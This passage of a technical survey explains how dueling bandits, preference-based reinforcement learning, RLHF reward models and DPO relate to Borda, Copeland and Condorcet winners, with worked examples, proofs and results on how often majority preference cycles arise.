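| Fixed preferences, regret achieved | sum of log T / Δ | n² log(nT) + n log² T + sum of n log(nT) / Δ² |
| Fixed preferences, lower bound | sum of log T / Δ | sum of log T / Δ² |
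| Changing preferences, regret achieved | √(nT) | n√(T log(nT)) + n^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3) |
| Changing preferences, lower bound | √(nT) | n^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The Condorcet rates match their lower bounds, and the Borda rates are within a factor of about n of theirs. With ten options and a million rounds, √(nT) is about 3,200 and n^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 21,500.

Borda regret is higher because a Borda learner must make comparisons against random rivals to gain information, and most of these rivals are well short of the best. Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons. A Condorcet learner can make many of them among its top contenders, where each comparison adds about Δ of regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. For a Borda learner, each comparison adds a roughly constant amount of regret, however small the gap, so the total stays at about 1/Δ².

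The exponent 2/3 has a similar explanation. Suppose the learner devotes a share ρ of its T rounds to random comparisons. These add regret proportional to ρT, while noise in its estimates adds about √(T/ρ). The two amounts are equal when ρ is T^(−1/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

The Condorcet results also rest on a much stronger assumption, which the Borda results don't need. Preferences may change, but the same option must win or tie against every other option in every round.

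### From options to policies

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects what the learner faces next, so the learner has to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, or state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. If chance plays a part, the same policy can produce many trajectories. A dueling bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

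People can compare single actions in a given state, states, or, most commonly, whole trajectories. They can't easily judge a policy directly, because it is a rule rather than an event. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) therefore compares policies through samples. P(π,π′) is the probability that a random trajectory from policy π is better than one from π′, with half a win for each policy if a judge can't compare the two trajectories. These probabilities form a preference matrix with policies as the options.

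Even with a perfect judge, the preference matrix can favor the policy with the lower average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies. One earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the other always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward picks the second policy 90% of the time, so the second is the Condorcet winner.

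They also prove that three policies can form a cycle. It is easy to construct one with numbers. Let each policy earn one of three rewards with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 12 | 6 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, even though every trajectory has a definite value, the judge never makes a mistake, and A has the highest average reward.

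Busa-Fekete and colleagues respond by no longer relying on a Condorcet winner. Their method keeps a population of policies, varies them, and uses sample trajectories to decide which ones survive into the next generation. It ranks policies by the Copeland criterion, which counts how many others each one beats. This ranking always puts the Smith set first. The Smith set is the smallest group of options in which every member beats everything outside the group. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. If the whole Smith set fits among the survivors, the method keeps all of it with high probability, and otherwise it keeps only members of the set.

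They also ask when a Condorcet winner among policies must exist. Under some continuity conditions, and if the judge considers only the states visited, there is always a randomised policy that no other policy beats. They call this a Condorcet winner, but it may only tie with its rivals, so it is really a maximal lottery. To guarantee an ordinary policy with the same property, they need a further condition, which they describe as quite strong. It rules out any change to the policy's settings that makes one transition between states more likely and another less likely. That seems to rule out almost everything, because the probabilities of moving from a state to each possible next state add up to 1, so raising one always lowers another.

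Xu and colleagues keep the Condorcet winner and add an assumption that guarantees one. They assume that if one policy has a higher expected reward than another, a random trajectory from the first beats a random trajectory from the second more than half the time, and that the excess over half is at least proportional to the difference in expected reward. The policy with the highest expected reward is then the Condorcet winner. The assumption holds, for instance, if a trajectory's chance of winning rises in proportion to its advantage in reward, but it fails for A, B and C above.

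With this assumption, Xu and colleagues can use dueling bandits to build a policy backwards from the last step. They run one bandit in each state at that step to find the best action, fix those actions, then move back one step and repeat. If a simulator is available and the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the method needs about H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best expected reward, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

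Ruling out cycles does not always guarantee a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that there may be none even when someone can rank all probability distributions over trajectories consistently from best to worst, with ties allowed. For example, a person might always prefer a higher chance of some outcome but rank certainty below everything else. Any chance below 100% can then be improved by raising it slightly, so none is best. The paper shows that an additional consistency condition on preferences ensures that an optimal policy exists.

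### Borda scores at every state

In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026), the learner picks a pair of options in each state it reaches and sees which one the user prefers, instead of comparing trajectories. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and chance in reinforcement learning. The pair can also affect the next state, as when the items on a recommendation page influence what the user wants next. Preferences may change arbitrarily between episodes, where an episode is one run through the model.

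The loss at each step is 1 minus the average Borda score of the two options in that state. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Neither definition requires a Condorcet winner. With only one step, this regret is the Borda regret defined above, apart from a small difference in scaling.

To estimate the scores, the algorithm reserves a small probability in every state for comparing a uniformly random pair. One such comparison gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of every option's score in that state. With n options, S states, H steps per episode and T episodes, and if the learner knows how its choices affect the next state, the regret is of order

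H × (Sn)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

once T is large. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If the chosen pair had no effect on the next state, the regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or three times smaller with 27 steps. The extra cost arises because the comparisons that reveal the Borda winner can also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. Having to learn the transitions as well adds only lower-order terms.

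The loss is based on Borda scores, which compare an option only with the others in the same state, so it doesn't measure whether one state is better than another. Suppose users like all ten options in one state equally. Each option scores 0.5, and the loss is 0.5 however good the options are. In another state, one mediocre option always beats nine terrible ones. It scores 0.95 by the paper's convention, and choosing it reduces the loss to 0.05. The best policy in this model would therefore steer users toward the second state.

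### What each method assumes

The remaining approach is to assume hidden rewards and try to recover them. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to do this with little overhead. Its interface compares each new trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the new trajectory wins 73% of the time, its hidden reward is about one point higher than the reference's. The interface passes this estimated difference to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and skips the comparisons when it can already predict the reward well enough. Fitting a reward model for a language model relies on the same idea.

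This method needs judges to be inconsistent. If the better trajectory always won, comparisons would show which reward was higher but not by how much, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. The method also requires a known function that turns differences in reward into win probabilities. For preferences that no hidden reward can explain, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead, which always exists if the learner can randomise.

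| What the method assumes | Methods |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner, plus some form of transitivity | Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean |
| Only a Condorcet winner | RUCB, the 2026 identification algorithm, MetaDueling |
| Hidden rewards that guarantee a Condorcet winner among policies | Xu and colleagues' backward search |
| Hidden rewards and a known link to win probabilities | Wang and colleagues' interface |
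| No Condorcet winner; the target is the Borda winner | The Borda reduction, SA-MiDEX, Tsuchiya and colleagues' algorithms |
| Neither winner; the target is a Copeland or von Neumann winner | Zoghi and colleagues' algorithms, the 2014 policy search, Wang and colleagues' second method |

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with hidden rewards, a trajectory with a higher reward than all the others is the Condorcet winner among trajectories, but there may be no Condorcet winner among policies. If all the rewards of A, B and C are multiplied by ten, any two of their trajectories differ by at least ten points, so the better one wins more than 99.99% of the time, but the three policies still form a cycle. Wang and colleagues' interface would still lead to A, because it maximises average reward rather than how often a policy wins.

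## How does RLHF come to choose a Borda winner?

Fitting a reward model assumes that hidden rewards explain people's choices. Annotators often disagree in ways that no set of rewards can reproduce, but developers fit a reward model to their choices anyway. In an idealised version of RLHF, the fitted rewards then rank responses by Borda score.

### The training loss

Take a single prompt with n possible responses, and write r(i) for the reward of response i. The logistic function is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the Bradley–Terry model gives i a probability of σ(r(i) − r(j)) of beating j. Each time an annotator picks i over j, the loss increases by

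−log σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The loss on one comparison is about 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is two points higher than the other's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the loss depends only on the preference matrix. Apart from a constant factor, it is

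L(r) = −[the sum of P(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) over every ordered pair of different responses].

### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

The theorem assumes that every response can have any score, independently of the others. If finite rewards r minimise L(r), then

r(i) > r(j) exactly when Borda(i) > Borda(j).

The proof has two steps.

1. **The derivative.** If we raise r(i) slightly, the loss from i's contest with j changes at the rate σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i,j). This is the model's predicted chance that i wins minus the actual chance. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero over all of i's rivals, so

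   [the sum of σ(r(i) − r(j)) over every j other than i] = (n − 1) × Borda(i).

2. **Monotonicity.** Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(k)) over all n responses. When t = r(i), this sum includes i's comparison with itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2. So f(r(i)) = (n − 1) × Borda(i) + 1/2. The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

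RLHF chooses a Borda winner because the best-fitting reward model has to predict the right total number of wins for each response, but can get individual comparisons wrong as long as the errors cancel.

The loss has no finite minimum if one group of responses wins every contest against the rest, because widening the reward gap between the two groups always reduces it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, for a small positive λ. The penalty adds λr(i) to the derivative, and this term also increases with r(i), so the same argument works.

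The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957, but they all assumed that the probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

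### Fitting the five-person colour example

In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, blue is the Condorcet winner and red is the Borda winner. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set green's reward to 0 and write r for red's and b for blue's. With the shares in the table below, the conditions for the best fit are

σ(r) + σ(r − b) = 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 for red,

σ(b) + σ(b − r) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for blue.

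The solution is r ≈ 1.546 and b ≈ 1.241. With these values, the predicted wins are 0.824 + 0.576 = 1.400 for red, 0.776 + 0.424 = 1.200 for blue, and 0.176 + 0.224 = 0.400 for green, all of which match the data.

| Contest | Share in the data | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by the same amount, about 17.6 percentage points, because each colour takes part in two contests and its two errors have to cancel. The model underestimates red's lead over green and overestimates red's chances against blue, so it predicts the wrong winner in the contest between red and blue.

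Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The loss at the best fit, summed over the three contests, is about 1.679. If we require blue's reward to be at least as high as red's, the lowest possible loss is 1.694, reached when both rewards are 1.386. Making the two rewards equal improves the prediction for red against blue, but worsens the predictions for the other two contests by more in total.

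### Disagreement that the reward model can't see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. The fitted rewards have to average over this context, and the theorem shows how they do so.

In a simulation testing whether RLHF chooses a Borda winner, each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth a. Options from 0.8 upward are worth 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so their average value is also a. The option with the highest average value is therefore 1. But the Borda score is about 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and only 0.45 to 0.55 for options from 0.8 upward, because each of these riskier options loses to almost every other option half the time. The fitted rewards closely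 followed the Borda scores, so a system trained on them would choose an option just below 0.8.

The rewards can also rank options by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if the hidden variation around each option's average is independent, has the same distribution for every option, and meets a mild condition on the distribution's shape. In the simulation, only the options from 0.8 upward vary, so the distribution is not the same for every option.

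They also trained reward models built on language models, using a dataset in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% with only the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% with both sets combined. This fits the idea that a reward model blends conflicting judgments, but many averaging rules would give something similar, so the simulation is better evidence for Borda specifically.

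### From rewards to a policy

When developers train the language model on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar responses. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y and π(y) for the trained model's. For one prompt, training maximises

[the average of r(y) under π] − β × KL(π, π₀).

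KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over y drawn from π. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*.

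Training therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that increases with its reward. Combined with the theorem, this means that the Borda winner gets the biggest proportional increase, but it doesn't necessarily end up as the most likely response. Here is what happens with the fitted colour rewards:

| Starting chances (red, blue, green) | β | Chances after training |
|---|---|---|
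| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 51%, 38%, 11% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.1 | 95%, 5%, 0% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 1 | 29%, 65%, 6% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.1 | 88%, 12%, 0% |

In the third row, red's chance rises by 46% and blue's by only 8%, but blue remains the most likely answer because it started far ahead. Red overtakes it only if β is below about 0.28. So "RLHF chooses the Borda winner" is strictly true only in the limit where the penalty disappears. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this limit as a rule that always selects the option with the highest Borda score.

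A weak penalty also magnifies small differences. Suppose there are only two responses, the starting model gives them equal chances, and 51% of annotators prefer the first. The fitted rewards differ by 0.04. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first response 51% of the time, which matches the annotators, but with β = 0.01 it gives that response 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the model would switch completely from one response to the other as support crosses 50%.

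### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It relies on rearranging the formula for π*:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between rewards, so the Z term cancels. For a comparison in which an annotator preferred i to j, DPO's loss is

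−log σ(s(i) − s(j)), where s(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

This is the same loss as before, with s in place of r. If the model can assign any probabilities to the responses and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the theorem applies to s. DPO then also raises the Borda winner's probability by the largest factor, even though it skips the reward model. In the colour example, it gives exactly the chances in the table.

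DPO and RLHF can still behave differently in practice. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO has no explicit penalty during training and tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. If everyone prefers the first of two responses, DPO's loss keeps falling as the second response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. In RLHF, the policy moves only a limited distance if the reward model stops training with a finite gap between the two rewards.

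One alternative, identity preference optimization, replaces the logistic loss with (s(i) − s(j) − 1)². This gives a finite answer even when preferences are unanimous. But if the comparisons again cover all pairs evenly, setting the derivative to zero gives

s(i) − [the average of s over all responses] = [2(n − 1)/n] × [Borda(i) − 1/2].

The scores are now a straight-line function of the Borda scores, so red still comes first.

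### Why majority labels give Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues report that when several annotators judge the same pair, the developers of many prominent systems train on the majority vote and treat the minority's votes as noise. This replaces each entry above one half in the preference matrix with 1, and each entry below one half with 0.

The theorem also applies to the new matrix. A response's average win probability is now the share of its rivals that it beats, so the fitted rewards rank responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues with implementing this rule by using majority results in the Bradley–Terry loss.

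In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now gets the highest reward. Any Condorcet winner likewise gets the highest reward, because only that response wins all n − 1 contests. In the three-colour cycle, each colour wins once, so all three rewards are equal.

With majority labels, blue wins every contest, so no finite rewards minimize the loss, and the fit needs a penalty on large rewards or some other limit. Majority labels also discard the margins of victory, so in the earlier ten-option example, the narrow Condorcet winner c now ranks above b, despite b's much higher Borda score.

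All of this assumes that the labels show the population's majority preference. If each pair gets only one label, there is no majority to take, and the average over many comparisons is still P(i,j). Small panels don't necessarily change the result either. Suppose a fresh panel of randomly chosen annotators votes on each comparison, and 60% of the population prefers blue in both of its contests.

| Annotators per panel | Chance that blue wins the vote | Red's Borda score | Blue's Borda score |
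|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.683 |

Red still gets the highest reward with panels of three, but blue overtakes it with panels of five. Varying the number of people who judge each comparison therefore gives a range of rules between Borda's and Copeland's.

### When responses share parameters

The theorem describes a reward model that has a free score for every response and has seen all the comparison probabilities. Real reward models have neither. A typical dataset contains only a few comparisons for each prompt, and a single neural network has to score every response to every prompt. Changing its parameters to fit one comparison also changes its scores for other responses. (Even with free scores, the choice of which responses to compare affects the Borda scores themselves.)

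This sharing can break a property that Borda's and Copeland's rules both have. If every annotator prefers one response to another, both rules rank the preferred response higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model can rank such a pair the wrong way round. A linear model's reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the response, called features, and training adjusts only the weights. This misranking can occur with the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses, even with complete data from every annotator.

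Ge and colleagues' example has six options, which *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces to four. The version below uses the same idea with round numbers. Two thirds of annotators always prefer the response with more of feature 1, and the other third prefer the response with more of feature 2.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Borda score | Fitted linear reward |
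|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.026 |
| Y | 10 | −30 | 0.56 | 0.434 |
| Z | 100 | −100 | 0.67 | 0.851 |

Everyone prefers X to W, because X has more of both features. But the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about −0.009 for feature 1 and −0.017 for feature 2. Both are negative, so X gets a lower reward than W.

The two weights have to fit all six contests. The split votes favour Z over Y and Y over the other two, and the best fit gives Z about twice Y's reward. Z has ten times as much of feature 1 as Y, so a positive weight on that feature alone would put Z much too far ahead. A negative weight on feature 2 comes closer, and a small negative weight on feature 1 corrects the remaining error. These weights rank X and W in the wrong order, but the two have such similar features that the mistake adds only 0.013 to the loss compared with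 a tie.

Z still comes first, as it would under Borda's rule or Copeland's. The failure is further down the ranking, but it would still affect a language model choosing between W and X.

Large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Some developers use a handful of such principles to guide the comparisons, and one response can easily be better than another on all of them. In the example, X could be both more helpful and more harmless than W and still get a lower reward.

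Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels makes a linear reward model follow the majority ranking whenever such a ranking exists and the model can represent it. But they also prove that any rule that uses only majority results and returns a linear reward must sometimes go against a unanimous vote. They propose a method that fills the ranking from the top down by Copeland score, restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

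It is less clear how much this matters for large reward models. Halpern and colleagues explain that the linear model corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer, whereas developers often train the rest of the network too. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width. However, they build each example for a model of a particular size, and larger models require examples with more responses. A sufficiently flexible network could assign any scores to a fixed set of responses. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that linear models respect unanimity under idealised conditions, in which the differences between compared responses are equally large and point evenly in all directions. Even then, the models can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

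Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards to real annotators' choices, recorded separately for each annotator. Their method, which penalises contradictions of unanimous and majority preferences, produced 16% fewer contradictions than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model therefore contradicts such preferences in real data as well as in constructed examples. The figure combines the two kinds of contradiction, so we can't tell from it how often a unanimous vote loses.

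## Why can a Condorcet winner be missing, and how can one tell?

Training on true majority labels gives the highest reward to a Condorcet winner, if there is one. Majority preferences can form a cycle because people disagree, because one person weighs several qualities at once, or because there are too few votes. Collecting more votes will usually remove a cycle caused by too few votes, but not one caused by either of the other two.

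### Where cycles come from

Ana, Bob and Carla each ranked the three colours consistently, but their majority preferences formed a cycle. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same can happen when people with different tastes compare AI systems.

A single judge can produce a cycle too. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give an example based on a 1954 observation by Kenneth May. The judge looks at a robot's position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose three behaviours compare like this:

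| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

B beats A on speed and stability, A beats C on position and speed, and C beats B on position and stability. The judge applies the same rule every time without error, but no behaviour beats both of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with features in place of voters. If the judge gave each behaviour a total score instead, there would be no cycle, because scores can always be ranked.

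Some judges switch criteria from one pair to the next. For example, a judge might pick the more accurate of two answers, but pick the shorter one if their accuracies are within three points of each other. If three answers have accuracies of 90, 88 and 86 and lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words, this judge prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, both for being shorter. But the judge prefers the first to the third because it is more accurate.

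A person's ranking can also change over time. Someone who follows Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings a third of the time each will produce the same preference matrix as the three of them together. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to record who made each comparison and ask some people the same question again.

Carelessness is less of a problem. If a judge presses the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.66. All the probabilities move toward one half, but none crosses it, so this kind of carelessness can't create a cycle in the true matrix, though it does make the matrix harder to estimate.

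### Cycles from too few votes

Suppose three options are equally good and each pair gets one vote, decided by a fair coin. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and one in which all three results are reversed. A quarter of such datasets therefore contain a cycle produced only by chance.

Collecting more votes doesn't help if the options really are equal. The majority of 101 coin flips is as random as a single flip, so the chance of a cycle is still one in four. More votes do help if there is a real difference. If A is better than B and B is better than C, and the better option wins each vote with probability 0.6 in all three pairs, then one vote per pair gives a cycle 24% of the time. With 101 votes per pair, the figure is about 2%. (If each majority is right with probability p, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p).)

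The chance of a cycle also depends on whether each person ranks all the options or judges only one pair. If three people each rank three equally good options at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, and only 12 of them (1 in 18) give a cycle. Cycles are less likely here because a person who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C. When a different annotator judges each pair, nothing links the answers in this way, and noise alone produces far more cycles.

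### A cycle doesn't always remove the winner

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but response D beats all three, then D is the Condorcet winner, and an algorithm such as RUCB can still find it. The cycle only prevents a consistent ranking of A, B and C.

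Conversely, if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no exact ties, there must be a cycle. Every option then loses to at least one other, so from any starting option we can keep moving to one that beats the current one. Because there are finitely many options, we eventually return to one we have already visited, and the steps in between form a cycle.

Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle. The same argument works for cycles of any length, so a search for cycles only needs to check groups of three.

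As the number of options grows, cycles become common much faster than Condorcet winners disappear. If a fair coin flip decides each pair, the chance that n options have a Condorcet winner is n/2^(n−1). For four options, that chance is 50%, and the chance of at least one cycle is 62.5%. For ten options, the chance of a winner is about 2%, and the chance of no cycles is about one in ten million.

### How often random rankings have a winner

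Voting theorists have mostly studied a model called impartial culture, in which every voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, give a formula for the chance that one particular option wins when the number of voters is very large. Multiplying it by n gives the chance that any option does:

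P(winner) = (n/√π) × ∫ e^(−u²) Φ(u)^(n−1) du,

where the integral runs over all values of u, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Here u represents how highly the voters happen to rank an option overall. For a given u, the option wins each contest with probability Φ(u), and so wins all n − 1 of them with probability Φ(u)^(n−1). The table compares the results with coin-flip votes.

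| Options | Random rankings, very many voters | Separate coin-flip votes on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 75% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 63.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 15.7% | Almost 0 |

For three options, Caizergues and colleagues find that the limit is close to the exact answer even for modest odd numbers of voters. With an even number, ties make a Condorcet winner noticeably less likely.

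With a small fixed number of voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero as the number of options, n, grows. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the chance as about 2.78/√n for three voters, or roughly 28% with 100 options and 3% with 10,000. For five voters, it falls in proportion to n^(−2/3). *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (Pittel, 2025) shows that when the number of voters grows too, the chance still goes to zero if that number grows faster than n⁴.

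These figures aren't forecasts for real data, because impartial culture describes a population with no overall preference between any two options. Any majority in a sample from it arises by chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls the model highly unrealistic and cites an argument by Regenwetter and others that impartial culture considerably underestimates how often a Condorcet winner exists.

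Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner is least likely when voters choose at random among rankings that are rotations of one another, like those of Ana, Bob and Carla. With three such voters and three options, there is a winner 7/9 of the time, compared with 17/18 for completely random rankings. As more voters are added, the chance of a winner falls toward zero, because the population they are drawn from has a cycle.

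The Mallows model, at the other extreme, treats voters' rankings as noisy copies of one true ranking. A ranking's probability falls by the same factor for each swap of neighbouring options needed to turn it into the true one. Caizergues and colleagues note that the top option in the true ranking then becomes the Condorcet winner with a probability that approaches 1 as voters are added. The chance of a Condorcet winner therefore depends heavily on whether people's rankings have something in common.

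### Liu and colleagues' bound

Liu and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to RLHF. In their model, each of m labelers (at least three) independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses. The rankings can be completely random or follow a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place the same way from the responses that remain. The weights must all stay between two positive limits that don't depend on n.

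The paper proves two separate results. One is about any cycle at all. The chance that the labelers' majority preferences contain at least one is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast. For random rankings, it's easy to see why. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three labelers, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the other groups. With 300 responses there are 100 groups, and the chance that none of them has a cycle is about 0.3%.

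The other result is about a missing winner. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists is proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. That is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number. This falls much more slowly than the chance of avoiding cycles. The chance of a winner still goes to zero if some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half follow the model.

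Liu and colleagues conclude from the first result that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. By their definition, a reward model captures preferences only if the majority's choice has the higher reward in every pair. A single cycle among bad responses makes that impossible, even if everyone agrees on the best response. The second result matters more for a system that only has to find the best response.

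Both results also depend on the panel staying the same size while the list of responses grows. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler ranks i above j with probability

P(i,j) = λ(i) / [λ(i) + λ(j)],

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the hidden score. The population that the labelers come from therefore has no majority cycles, and if one response has a higher weight than all the others, it is the population's Condorcet winner. Cycles appear in the panel because a few labelers are a noisy sample of that population.

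Suppose one response has a weight of 100, all the others have a weight of 1, and there are three labelers. A given rival then beats the strong response about 0.03% of the time. With 100 responses, there is a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, and a missing winner becomes likely only with several thousand. A language model can produce that many, which Liu and colleagues use to justify letting the number of responses n go to infinity, but the bound is of little use for a choice between a handful of responses when one is clearly better.

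### Preferences that guarantee a winner

Duncan Black, who proposed the compromise rule described earlier, also gave the best-known guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line, such as from shortest to longest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is always the Condorcet winner.

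For example, suppose five annotators are choosing the length of an answer. Their favourites are 50, 100, 200, 200 and 800 words, so the median is 200. The three annotators whose favourites are 200 or more vote for 200 over anything shorter, and the four whose favourites are 200 or less vote for it over anything longer. The annotators can disagree on the best length, as long as they agree on the order of the lengths and each likes lengths less as they move away from a favourite in either direction.

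Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences aren't single-peaked, whatever order we put the colours in. If they were, the middle colour would be nobody's last choice, but each of the three colours is someone's last choice.

Answers to a prompt usually differ in more than length, and a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed once voters care about positions in two or more dimensions. Winners are still fairly common in models where people prefer nearby options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a simulation by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50.

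### Reading a finite dataset

If we have only observed vote shares, we have to allow for error in each one. To show that c is the Condorcet winner, we need the confidence interval for c's share against every other option to lie entirely above one half. To show that there is no winner, we need every option to have at least one opponent against which its interval lies entirely below one half. Many datasets will not be enough to show either.

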